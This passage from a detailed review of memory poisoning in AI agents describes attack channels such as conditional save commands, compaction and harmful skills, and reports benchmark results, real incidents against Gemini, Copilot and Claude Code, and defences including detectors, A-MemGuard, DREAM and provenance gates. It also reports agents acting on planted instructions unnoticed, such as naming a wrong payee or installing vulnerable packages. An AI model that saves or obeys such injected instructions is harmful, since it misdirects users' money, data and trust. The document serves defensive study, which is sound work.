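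A single attack email, which arrived before all the others, led the assistant to save an instruction to forward messages about internal code to an address outside the company. Bryan and colleagues then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten for each of the three choices. Only the ten that needed a reply were about internal code, so only they could trigger the planted instruction. The attack succeeded in 4 of those 10 cases.

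In the other six, the assistant replied without checking its memory. Bryan and colleagues then changed its standing instructions, telling it to search its memory before replying and to save new information relevant to the user's work. The attack's success rate rose to over 80%. More frequent searches helped the attacker because the harmful note was stored with the useful ones. A developer might easily make the same change to get better-informed replies.

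With 4 successes in only 10 emails, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%, and even that interval assumes the emails were independent, although they all depended on one planted note. Bryan and colleagues don't give the count behind the "over 80%" figure. The test also provides little evidence of how often an assistant would save such a note.

The user would have had little reason to suspect an attack, because the assistant still handled unrelated mail correctly. The assistant sometimes revealed the attack by mentioning the forwarding in its reply, but rewording the planted instruction made the attack much harder to notice.

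### Four ways into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied the writing stage more systematically. They describe an agent's memory as

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, W, R)$$

where $S$ is the store, $W$ is a write function that turns the current context into an update of the store, and $R$ is a retrieval function that selects entries for a given query. In the systems they analysed, $R$ returns entries without verifying their origin.

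There are four write channels, or ways in which $W$ can run:

1. **Explicit instruction.** Something in the context tells the agent to save a piece of information, and the agent saves it as given.
2. **Standing policy.** The developer has told the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the model judges incoming content by that rule.
3. **Compaction.** When the context fills up or the session ends, the agent condenses what happened and saves the summary.
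4. **Experience turned into procedure.** After completing a task, the agent writes down the steps as a reusable skill.

An attacker who uses the first channel can control what the entry says. With the other three, the model selects what to save, so the attacker's content has to look worth keeping. A harmful skill is especially serious because the agent carries out the skill's steps, whereas it only uses a stored fact in its reasoning.

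Dash and colleagues trace these channels to nine weaknesses at three levels:

| Level | Weakness | Channels it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model can't reliably separate instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | The model can't reliably tell which source a passage came from | Standing policy, compaction |
| Prompt | The rule for what to save is vague | Standing policy |
| Prompt | The instructions for compaction don't distinguish trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
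| System | Nothing checks an entry before it enters memory | All except skills |
| System | Content from all sources shares one context | All except skills |
| System | Outside content can affect when compaction happens | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks a new skill | Experience turned into procedure |
| System | An agent that refines its own skills treats a harmful step as sound if it ran without error | Experience turned into procedure |

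Only two of the nine come from the model itself. The other seven come from the instructions and software around it, so switching to a better model won't remove them.

### OpenClaw and HERMES

Dash and colleagues then attacked two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with their default memory settings. HERMES, from Nous Research, can write its own skills, which OpenClaw could not do in this test. They used MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases involving email, calendars, web pages, files and other everyday material. The simulated attacker can't see or edit the memory, change the developer's instructions or write as the user.

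Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent works on a task whose material contains the attack, and a judge model then checks the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase. In the second, the user asks about a related subject, and the judge checks whether the response follows the planted instruction.

Dash and colleagues call the first result the attack success rate and the second the retrieval success rate. The names are a little misleading, since the first measures only writing and the second measures influence on the agent's response. The second rate also covers only the cases in which writing succeeded. To get the chance that an attack makes it all the way through, one has to multiply them:

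$$P(\text{write and influence}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{influence} \mid \text{write})$$

The table gives both rates and their product, in percent.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: write | Influence if written | Both | HERMES: write | Influence if written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to save something | 18.25 | 44.23 | 8.1 | 42.67 | 86.33 | 36.8 |
| Command that waits for the user's next reply | 67.89 | 13.79 | 9.4 | 76.00 | 92.76 | 70.5 |
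| Repeated claim that survives compaction | 45.10 | 11.31 | 5.1 | 85.17 | 69.86 | 59.5 |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 0.5 | 64.50 | 42.12 | 27.2 |
| False record of a past success | 31.67 | 11.72 | 3.7 | 73.33 | 35.45 | 26.0 |
| Harmful step in a skill | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33 | 61.67 | 36.0 |

In the first two rows for OpenClaw, the conditional command succeeds in writing to memory almost four times as often as the explicit one. But OpenClaw acts on the resulting notes much less often, so the end-to-end rates are about the same, at 9.4% and 8.1%. On HERMES, the conditional command remains ahead end to end, at 70.5% against 36.8%.

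HERMES's average write rate is about twice OpenClaw's, but its end-to-end rate, averaged across attack classes, is about eight times as high (about 43% versus 5%).

Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from the software and instructions around it. HERMES has a more permissive rule for what to save, and it starts compacting its memory at 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Similarly, Microsoft's email assistant became easier to exploit once it had instructions to check its memory every time.

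The row for plausible false facts shows how much a cautious saving rule can help. These attacks contain no command, and every detector that Dash and colleagues tried missed more than half of the attacks that lacked an obvious signal. OpenClaw still saved only 8% of the false facts, while HERMES saved nearly two-thirds.

The exact rates may not carry over to other settings. Dash and colleagues used only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, they placed the content next to the user's request, labeled as untrusted external data, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. The label probably made the attacks less successful, but skipping the fetching step may have made them more successful. The second session always involves a related subject, so the influence rates don't account for the chance that the subject never comes up again.

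### Newer models and other memory systems

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked planted instructions over longer periods in *MemoryDojo*. They ran GPT-5.6-Luna with five open-source memory systems and inserted the attack once, in a tool result during the first session. The agent then carried on with ordinary tasks.

The table covers 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, each within a single field such as banking or travel. All figures are percentages. For the last column, another model tuned the attack text to each memory system, to represent a more determined attacker.

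| Memory system | Runs in which the attack entered memory | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Runs with at least one later effect | The same, with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92 | 89.84 | 21.02 | 45.70 | 70.97 |
| Graphiti | 98.39 | 33.43 | 7.76 | 24.73 | 30.11 |
| Letta | 98.92 | 64.88 | 15.30 | 16.67 | 50.54 |
| Mem0 | 60.75 | 56.70 | 7.90 | 14.52 | 39.78 |
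| Memora | 97.85 | 86.18 | 20.38 | 38.71 | 66.67 |

Four of the five systems saved at least part of the attack almost every time. Mem0 did so less often, possibly because it uses a model to extract individual facts and loses some of the rest. The systems differ more in retrieval. A-MEM searches whole notes from past sessions and usually finds the planted text. Graphiti also stores the text but returns short facts about how things are related, which often leave it out. Even when a system retrieved the text, the agent acted on it only about a quarter of the time, or 14% with Mem0.

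In Letta, the instruction had a later effect in only one run in six, yet the agent acted on it in 15% of all later tasks. This suggests that in the affected runs, the instruction influenced most later tasks. Letta keeps part of its memory permanently in the context, which would explain this.

In all five systems, the harmful content also spread to new entries. When an agent acts on a planted instruction, the software may record that action as a new memory, which can then serve as a precedent for the instruction. In the untuned runs, between 18% and 40% of the sessions that retrieved harmful content retrieved at least one of these new memories, so deleting the original note might not be enough.

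Most of these tests start with an empty memory, which may exaggerate the risk to an assistant that someone has used for months. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with around 50 ordinary conversations and tasks from different fields, the planted entries had to compete with more memories for retrieval. The agent then acted on the attack in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with Letta it never did. Small rates still add up over a long sequence of tasks, and with Memora the attack affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

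Yang and colleagues repeated the tuned attacks with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Among the memory systems, Graphiti had the lowest rate of affected tasks with every model, and A-MEM and Memora consistently had high rates.

Other recent studies report higher figures, but for different measures. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once an agent had saved a rule planted through outside content, it followed that rule in 59% to 76% of later sessions, depending on the combination of agent and model. The first session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and an agent that saved nothing could be prompted again. The study is therefore better evidence of how saved rules affect agents' behavior than of how often agents save them.

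A user would often miss the effect, because in 56% of the eligible cases, on average, the agent made the attacker's choice while completing the task and showing no unusual behaviour. In one example, an agent prepares an expense summary as requested but names the wrong company as the recipient of the money.

Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude Code with the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, and counted every case towards the rate. The agent read a web page containing a planted instruction about how to rank sellers, and later had to rank them in a new session. When the instruction was ordinary text, the agent saved it in 60% of cases and made the attacker's choice in 42.5%. With a clean page, it made that choice in 2.5%.

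*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) also reports that agents often save outside instructions, with malicious rules entering the memory of Claude Code and OpenClaw in 61.7% to 77.5% of tests. Gadgil and colleagues, however, had trouble getting Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to overwrite their own memory files on the basis of outside content. Their tests were informal and targeted instruction files that users normally write themselves, which agents seem to treat as more privileged. An agent may well protect such a file and still save a "preference" from an outside source in its ordinary notes.

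Gadgil and colleagues therefore planted the instructions by hand and measured what happened next, with ten trials per combination:

| Model | Exposed a private key | Installed a vulnerable package | Recommended a planted brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger models refused the most obviously harmful instruction but usually installed the package, which looked like routine project setup. GPT-5.2 scored zero in that column, but it still accepted the instruction as legitimate. It left the installation to the user and, in one example, copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace.

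Refusing an instruction also doesn't remove it. Claude Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but in the repeated tests it left the planted rule in the file every time. When it noticed the brand instruction, it typically warned the user and asked before deleting anything. That is sensible for an agent editing someone else's files, but a weaker model that opens the same workspace later could still follow the rule.

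### Cases in real products

In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated memory poisoning against Google's Gemini in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Gemini generally avoided calling sensitive tools while it processed untrusted content. Rehberger got around this with a document that told Gemini to save a memory when the user next replied, and Gemini treated the reply as permission. It stored false personal details and repeated one of them when asked. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. The attack requires the user to open a malicious document and keep chatting, and Gemini shows a notice when it saves something. In the classification by Dash and colleagues, the attack is a conditional command, the class with the highest write rate on OpenClaw.

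Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror also reported cases to Microsoft, which has published a simplified, hypothetical scenario based on those reports. In it, a user opens a shared document and nothing happens. Days later, an unrelated conversation activates the instructions hidden in the document, the assistant updates its memory, and the attacker starts receiving changes to the user's schedule.

Gadgil and colleagues report that Cisco compromised Claude Code in a different way, using a malicious software package that changed the agent's memory files directly. The change survived across projects, sessions and restarts. Anthropic has patched this vulnerability. A stricter rule about what to remember would not have prevented the attack, because the agent never decided to save anything.

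The most widespread documented attempts come from ordinary businesses. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the business that made the button as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different examples from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance. The request arrives as the user's own message, so an assistant that carefully separates users from outside content could still accept it. Dash and colleagues did not test attacks that arrive this way.

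Microsoft counted attempts, so it's unknown how many assistants saved the request or changed their recommendations because of it. The company says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported.

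## What does memory hardening ask for, and can harmful entries be screened out?

Memory hardening is one of the main defences that Bryan and colleagues recommend to developers. Some of its controls limit which parts of a system can read or write memory. Others screen for harmful content, which works fairly well for explicit commands but poorly for false statements that look like ordinary facts.

### Microsoft's advice from 2025

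The white paper by Bryan and colleagues asks developers to:

- put trust boundaries between different types and scopes of memory, so that the system doesn't blindly trust whatever it has saved
- give each component only the read and write access it needs, especially where several agents share a memory
- monitor memory while the system is running
- let users edit stored memories
- prepare a way to repair memory after a poisoning.

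In the email assistant, a boundary between types of memory could separate facts about suppliers from rules about handling mail. It makes sense to check rules more strictly, because a wrong fact can mislead the assistant but a wrong rule can make it send mail to a stranger every day. A boundary between scopes could keep a note from one person's mailbox from reaching an assistant that the whole team uses.

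Bryan and colleagues also proposed two remedies after their poisoning test. "Authenticated memorization" requires something outside the assistant to approve each memory update. "Contextual validation" requires the system to check that a retrieved memory is relevant and accurate before the assistant acts on it. They didn't report rerunning the test with either remedy, so it's unknown how many attacks they would have stopped.

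User approval of memory updates is hard to rely on. Microsoft notes that agents usually write to memory outside the user's direct interaction with them, and people tire of approval requests. Partly because of this fatigue, bypassing human approval was the failure that Microsoft's red team exploited most consistently in the year before the taxonomy's 2026 revision. Approval is probably most useful for a few consequential entries, such as a new rule about who receives mail.

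### Controls from writing to repair

Dash and colleagues call a precise, narrow rule for what the agent saves to memory the simplest first line of defence, since the agent with the more cautious rule saved far fewer attacks in their tests. They also recommend separating trusted from untrusted content when the agent summarises a session, so that a claim from a web page doesn't end up beside the user's own statements.

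Other controls inspect each entry before the system saves it. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, classifiers look for injected instructions and remove them. A separate check, Task Adherence, compares a request to save something with what the user was trying to do. If the user only asked for a summary of a shared document, an instruction in the document to remember a new contact should fail this check. Microsoft says Copilot is designed to run Task Adherence on "every explicit memory write", so it is unclear how far the check covers memories that the system infers on its own.

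Authenticated writes can also use digital signatures, where the system keeps only entries signed by an authorised writer. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested this against forged records of reasoning that lead an agent to skip a safety step. The attacks succeeded 99% to 100% of the time on all three models, the same as with no defence. This is unsurprising if the agent is itself an authorised writer, because a signature only shows who wrote an entry, and an agent that has accepted a false claim will put a valid signature on it.

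Once an entry is in storage, the main risks are that the wrong people read it or that someone changes it directly. Copilot's memories follow the same rules as other mailbox data, including encryption and isolation between customer organisations. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source tool that computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for values that shouldn't change, so that any later alteration produces a mismatch. This could catch a malicious software package that edits protected memory files, as in Cisco's attack on Claude Code. But it can't help when the agent saved the harmful note itself, because the hash then matches that note. The tool also has rules for recognising suspicious content, but its developer calls them "a first layer" because attackers can read the published rules and disguise text to get past them.

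Checks at retrieval deal with entries that were harmless when the agent saved them but have since become outdated, and with harmful entries that got past the earlier checks. The system can check whether a memory is still up to date, whether anyone has altered it and whether it is relevant to the current task. For example, if the user asks for a contract summary, the assistant doesn't need to retrieve a note about forwarding invoices.

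A final check can come just before the agent acts. Ordinary code could stop the email assistant from writing to an unknown address, whatever its notes contain. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* included an extreme version, where the agent ignored its memory and performed the safety step every time. Attack success fell to 0%, but the agent could no longer skip the step when skipping was legitimate. Ignoring memory is reasonable for a few high-risk actions, but doing so for every action would leave little use for memory.

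### Repairing a poisoned memory

Repair begins with finding the harmful entries, which can be difficult because the agent may have written new entries based on the original poisoned one. *MemAudit* (2026) replays the agent's decision with and without an entry to measure how much that entry contributed, and also looks for entries with unusual connections to the rest of the memory. It combines the two signals to rank suspects and removes the highest-ranked ones. On GPT-4o, this reduced the success rate of MINJA, the query-based attack from 2025, from 70.0% to 0% in question answering and from 83.3% to 0% in a longer reasoning task. The method is limited when poisoned entries are dense.

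Deleting a memory is risky if the diagnosis is wrong. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, instead reduce the influence of suspicious entries gradually. Their system, DREAM, ranks memories for retrieval by

$$\mathrm{Score}(q, m_i) = w_i(t)\cos(v_q, v_i)$$

where $v_q$ and $v_i$ are embeddings of the query and the memory, the cosine measures their similarity, and $w_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1. DREAM periodically adds a little random noise to each memory's embedding and scores how stable the memory is. A low score compared with other memories makes an entry suspicious, and its weight then shrinks:

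$$w_i(t+1) = w_i(t)\,e^{-\lambda_i(t)}$$

The decay rate $\lambda_i$ rises with suspicion and falls if the memory has proved useful in past tasks. A rate of 0.7, for instance, roughly halves the weight each round. A memory that looks stable again and has been useful can regain weight, which would be impossible after deletion.

On a health-records task with GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM reduced attack success from 100% to 2.14%, while accuracy on harmless tasks rose from 70.83% to 85.03%. These results may not carry over well to other settings. The suspicion score is the sum of three terms, two of which depend on the same similarity. One of those two is redundant in principle, yet removing it raised attack success to 77%, so the method may be sensitive to how its parts are scaled. On a question-answering task, a poorly chosen setting cut accuracy from 61.2% to 32.4%.

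### What Copilot does and what Microsoft is aiming for

In June 2026, Microsoft published five principles for agent memory and described Copilot's current protections. It says the principles reflect "where we're headed", so they aren't a list of finished features. The table compares the principles with the current protections.

| Principle | What it asks for | Protections Microsoft describes as available |
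|---|---|---|
| Establish intent and provenance before saving | Save only what fits the user's intent and the service's purpose, and record its source | Classifiers on writes; Task Adherence on explicit writes |
| Enforce boundaries outside the model | Use deterministic software to control access and isolation | Isolation between organisations; the security and compliance rules for mailbox data |
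| Treat retrieval as a risk decision | Check relevance, freshness and tampering again before use | No specific check at retrieval |
| Give security teams visibility over the whole lifecycle | Record what changed, when, why and from where, and who tried to gain access | An audit event when a memory changes |
| Keep users in control | Let users review, edit and delete memories | Policy settings for a whole organisation; search and removal through compliance tools |

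The audit event helps investigators. If an assistant starts sending schedules to an outsider, an analyst can look for a recent memory update and combine it with other security logs. Microsoft aims to trace a memory from the source document to its effects on later conversations, so the analyst wouldn't have to reconstruct that path.

The principle and the product differ most in the retrieval row. This difference matters because a harmful entry that gets past the write checks can remain in memory for months. Microsoft gives no attack success rates for Copilot with and without these protections, and their availability depends on a customer's configuration and licence.

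### Hardening the session as well

Microsoft's advice to developers on session context contamination, in its 2026 revision of the taxonomy, is to treat the agent's accumulated context as "a security-relevant data structure", that is, to protect the running text of a session much as they would a database.

Microsoft lists four controls under "adversarial session hardening". The system records where each part of the context came from and keeps trusted instructions structurally separate from retrieved content. It also monitors the session for unusual accumulation and limits how much outside content can influence the agent's reasoning. Suppose the email assistant reads forty messages from the same stranger, each with a small claim about a supplier. A filter that checks them one at a time may find nothing wrong, but a monitor of the whole session could detect that nearly all the assistant's information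 about the supplier comes from one outside sender.

The limit on outside content could be inconvenient, since many useful tasks consist mostly of reading it. When a user asks for a summary of a hundred-page contract, for example, most of the session's content will come from the contract. Microsoft gives no thresholds or test results for these controls.

### How well do detectors work?

Many developers will first try an existing prompt-injection detector. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on memory poisoning and also retrained or adapted three of them for that task. The most capable of the four, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter language model to inspect the text.

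In the table, the true positive rate is the share of attacks a detector flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flagged. Attacks with a strong signal contain an explicit command, a conditional command or a repeated claim. Those with a weak signal use a plausible fact, a false record of a past success or a harmful step in a skill. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | True positives | False positives | Strong-signal attacks flagged | Weak-signal attacks flagged |
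|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 0.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 53.33 | 28.86 | 10.74 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 45.00 | 68.33 | 28.34 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 1.00 | 84.44 | 42.50 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 5.33 | 48.33 | 46.66 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 8.67 | 72.78 | 43.33 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 2.67 | 74.45 | 42.34 |

DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks, so using it here would be worse than not screening at all. PromptArmor did best but still missed almost a third of all attacks. The overall rates depend on the mix of attacks, about 60% of which had a strong signal. If attackers used only weak-signal methods, PromptArmor's rate would be 42.5%.

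Even a low false positive rate can cause trouble because attacks are rare in ordinary use. If a share $\pi$ of incoming texts is harmful, and a detector has true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

If one text in a thousand were harmful, about 6% of PromptArmor's alarms would be correct, or roughly one real attack for every 15 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Having a person investigate each one would be expensive, but declining to save the text might do little harm.

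Retraining had mixed results. PIGuard caught many more weak-signal attacks but slightly fewer strong-signal ones, and its false positive rate rose sixteenfold. If one text in a thousand were an attack, it would raise about 112 false alarms per real attack, up from about 9. CommandSans caught more of both kinds of attack with far fewer false positives, although it still flagged nearly 9% of harmless texts. PromptArmor caught fewer of both after it was adapted. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural. The PromptArmor results support this, since it relies on a large general model, which would presumably need less specialised training.

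### Why a plausible false fact gets through

A detector of this kind decides from the text alone. Suppose an email says that a supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The email assistant should remember the number only if the message is honest, but a fraudulent message may be worded identically, so the detector can't tell from the text whether the claim is true.

The total variation distance from the discussion of instructions and data gives a precise version of this point. For any detector that reads only the text,

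$$t - f \le \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV now measures how far the harmful texts differ from the harmless ones. If false facts look exactly like true ones, TV is 0, and the detector can't catch a larger share of the false facts than it flags of the true ones. Better training can't change this, because there is no pattern in the text to learn.

The weak-signal attacks tested by Dash and colleagues don't quite reach that extreme, though the researchers describe them as "semantically indistinguishable" from legitimate content. PromptArmor caught 42.5% of them while flagging only 1% of harmless texts, so many of the attacks must have contained some clue. One example is an instruction for people to enter their login details at an unfamiliar web address, which a careful reader might question. An ordinary false date or price would give a detector fewer clues.

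*Utility Under Attack* (2026) tests this simpler case with plain sentences that state wrong facts. The agent it attacks has a four-stage content screen that catches 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and flags only 1.5% of harmless texts full of suspicious words. The screen performs well compared with the detectors above, but the false statements contained nothing for it to detect because, in the paper's words, "this attack has no payload".

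Catching such entries requires information from outside the text. Dash and colleagues suggest checking a candidate memory against what the agent may store, which actions it may take and which addresses it may contact. A list of approved addresses would block the fake login page no matter how convincing the accompanying sentence was, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong delivery date.

### Comparing memories with one another

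Another source of outside information is the rest of the agent's memory. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, use it to find entries that lead the agent to unusual conclusions. Their defence works in five steps:

1. The system retrieves several memories related to the user's request, four in most of the tests.
2. For each memory separately, the model explains how it would use that memory to handle the request. The system turns the explanation into a chain of entities and relations, called a reasoning path.
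3. The system scores how far each path differs from the others. It excludes a memory if the score is above a threshold.
4. It saves the rejected path as a "lesson" in a separate memory.
5. Before the agent acts, the system compares its plan with the stored lessons. If a similar lesson exists, the agent has to reconsider.

For example, three memories may show the email assistant sending invoices to the accounts department while a fourth shows it sending them to an outside address. The fourth might look reasonable alone but stands out next to the others. Wei and colleagues designed the lessons to stop the agent from saving a bad decision and using it as a precedent.

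This defence assumes that most of the retrieved memories are sound. The assumption is weaker for a new user with few memories, and for an agent that has already copied a harmful instruction into several entries. The defence could also reject a correct memory because it is new. For example, when a supplier really changes its bank account, the first note about the change conflicts with the earlier entries about that account.

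*A-MemGuard*, published at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, claims to cut attack success by over 95%. That figure fits the retrieval stage on the health-records task, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2% in three of the four configurations and to zero in the fourth. The agent's final behaviour improved less. The table gives end-to-end success rates, in percent, for AgentPoison, the direct-access attack from 2024. It includes a later test by Liu and colleagues on newer models with the same type of retrieval.

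| Tested by | Model | Task | No defence | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Health records | 100.00 | 36.17 |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Health records | 100.00 | 36.17 |
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | General questions | 36.00 | 23.25 |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | General questions | 48.14 | 42.85 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Health records, eICU | 100.00 | 65.24 |
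| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Health records, MIMIC-III | 100.00 | 12.12 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | General questions | 60.00 | 7.00 |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Health records, eICU | 62.50 | 11.76 |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Health records, MIMIC-III | 37.50 | 3.60 |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | General questions | 80.00 | 62.00 |

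The defence helped in every row, by between 5 and 88 percentage points. With another retrieval method, Wei and colleagues reduced the health-records rate to 12.77% for GPT-4o-mini and 6.38% for Llama. Liu and colleagues were comparing A-MemGuard with their own system, so they had less reason to get the best results from A-MemGuard. Still, their results vary too much between models and tasks for a developer to predict how well the defence would work in a new agent.

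Wei and colleagues reduced the average success rate of attacks through ordinary conversation from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini. In their tests on health records with Llama, retrieving eight memories instead of two also cut end-to-end attack success from 42.13% to 4.25%, probably because a single bad entry stands out more in a larger group. However, the model must produce a separate explanation for each additional memory, which makes the defence slower.

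Accuracy on harmless tasks fell in some tests and rose in others. On health records with GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 83.0% to 71.3%, while on general questions it rose from 63.0% to 76.7%. A hospital would probably not consider an 11.7-point drop the "minimal utility cost" that the paper claims.

Pan and colleagues tested five defences with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, including an adapted version of A-MemGuard. Their attacks changed the content of memory, the evidence behind it, the situations it covered, or the choice and merging order of records. Without a defence, the attacks' average success rate was 58.8%. A keyword filter had no effect, sanitising the memory reduced the rate by 0.3 percentage points, and a language-model judge reduced it by 1.3 points. Task Shield, which checks whether actions serve the user's task, reduced it by 4.5 points. A-MemGuard reduced it the most, by 8.2 points.

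Nearly all of A-MemGuard's improvement came from attacks on merge order, whose success rate fell from 56.8% to 21.4%. A-MemGuard made no difference when the researchers wrote harmful content directly into memory. Some of these attacks used only authentic records, which none of the defences was built to handle, so the small reductions partly reflect a mismatch between the defences and the test.

### What the defences cost in normal use

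Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a defence usually runs when there is no attack. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four simple defences without attacks, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the Mem0 memory system. The agent processed five long conversations and answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran each condition three times and changed only the defence.

The defences included a filter for known attack phrases and a rule that blocked anything not written by the user. An anomaly detector used the model to check whether each conversational turn looked suspicious, and a reranker used it to decide whether to trust each retrieved memory.

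| Defence | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | +0.7 | includes zero | 0% | none |
| User-only rule | +0.8 | includes zero | 0% | none |
| Anomaly detector | +4.7 | +0.4 to +9.1 | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Reranker | +0.6 | −2.6 to +3.8 | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |
| All four together | +4.7 | +0.1 to +9.4 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns and 1.3% of retrieved memories |

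None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, though the study was too small to rule out a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik doesn't treat the anomaly detector's gain in accuracy as real, because blocking one turn changes which memories the system extracts afterwards, which can shift results by chance. Accuracy on one conversation rose by 9 points even under the user-only rule, which never blocked anything.

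The reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, often because it judged a short memory without the question or the original conversation. In a check of 50 withheld memories, only 2 gave good reason for distrust. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only 3 of those cases, so the accuracy figures barely reflect the problem. Bhowmik suggests giving the reranker the missing context, which would use more tokens.

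An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but it used a different model for the reranker condition than for the undefended agent. A new comparison showed that the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points. This mistake is easy to make when a defence runs on its own model, so a developer should also test that model without the defence.

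These drawbacks may be greater for an email assistant. The benchmark consists of personal conversations, and the software treated every turn as coming from the user, so the user-only rule had nothing to block. With email, the rule would stop the assistant from remembering a delivery date in a supplier's message. Bhowmik also cites a result from AgentDojo, a test of tool-using agents, in which false alarms from a prompt-injection detector cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

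More elaborate defences also take more time. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, an agent with A-MemGuard needed about 380 seconds and 75,000 tokens to answer ten queries, while one with DREAM needed 178 seconds and 46,000 tokens. At 38 seconds per query, A-MemGuard might be acceptable for an assistant that sorts mail overnight, but a user waiting for a reply would notice the delay.

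## Does recording where a memory came from stop poisoning?

Content screening can't distinguish a plausible false statement from a true one, but the software can identify the channel each message came through. Provenance-based defences record that channel, along with anything an entry was derived from, and decide from that record what the entry may be used for. If a web page contains a statement that the user has approved a payment, the software still records the statement's source as a web page.

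In tests, these defences have been good at stopping poisoned memories from triggering actions such as payments, provided the record of a memory's source is correct and is kept when the agent takes notes. They have done less to keep false statements out of the agent's answers, and they make true facts from outside sources harder for the agent to use.

### From a web page to an action

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), which has six trust levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Suppose the email assistant reads a supplier's website that gives an address for invoices.

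1. **Storage.** The model writes a note containing the address. Software outside the model adds the source and the trust level, here "external". The model can't edit these fields, so the words "confirmed by the user" inside the note have no effect.
2. **Retrieval.** Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to send the supplier an invoice. The memory system returns the note with its label.
3. **Proposal.** The model proposes an email to the stored address.
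4. **Matching.** Ordinary code looks for the memories that the address came from. If several match, it uses the least trusted one.
5. **Gate.** The code compares the trust level with the risk of the action. An external memory is enough for reading, but sending an email requires a user-confirmed one, so the gate stops the email.
6. **Confirmation.** If the user approves, the software records the approval for that address and that kind of action, and the email can go out.

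The assistant could use the same note to tell the user what the website said, and it wouldn't need approval to do so. PPMF restricts the actions that a memory from an outside source can cause, but the assistant can still use the memory as information.

### How a summary erases the source

When an agent condenses what it has read into a note, it can easily lose track of the source. Xu and colleagues call this memory provenance laundering. In their example, a web page's suggestion about a workflow turns into a note about how the user normally works. The note may contain no suspicious wording, but it seems to have the user's authority.

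Attack success rates can hide this problem. In one test based on the AgentDojo tasks, a small model's notes led to the harmful action in only 8.3% of malicious cases, but they presented outside content as the user's history or as an established procedure in 99%. More of those notes might lead to harmful actions with a different request or a model that follows instructions more readily.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) uses a judge model to check directly whether a note has lost the source of a claim. For example, "the supplier's website gives this address" preserves the source, while "invoices go to this address" presents the claim as plain fact. The judge does not consider whether the claim is true, since a true claim can lose its source just as easily.

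The rule that Xu and colleagues propose is that summarising can't raise authority:

$$\mathrm{auth}(q, m) \preceq \min_{\preceq}\{\mathrm{auth}(o_i) : o_i \in \mathrm{supp}(q)\}$$

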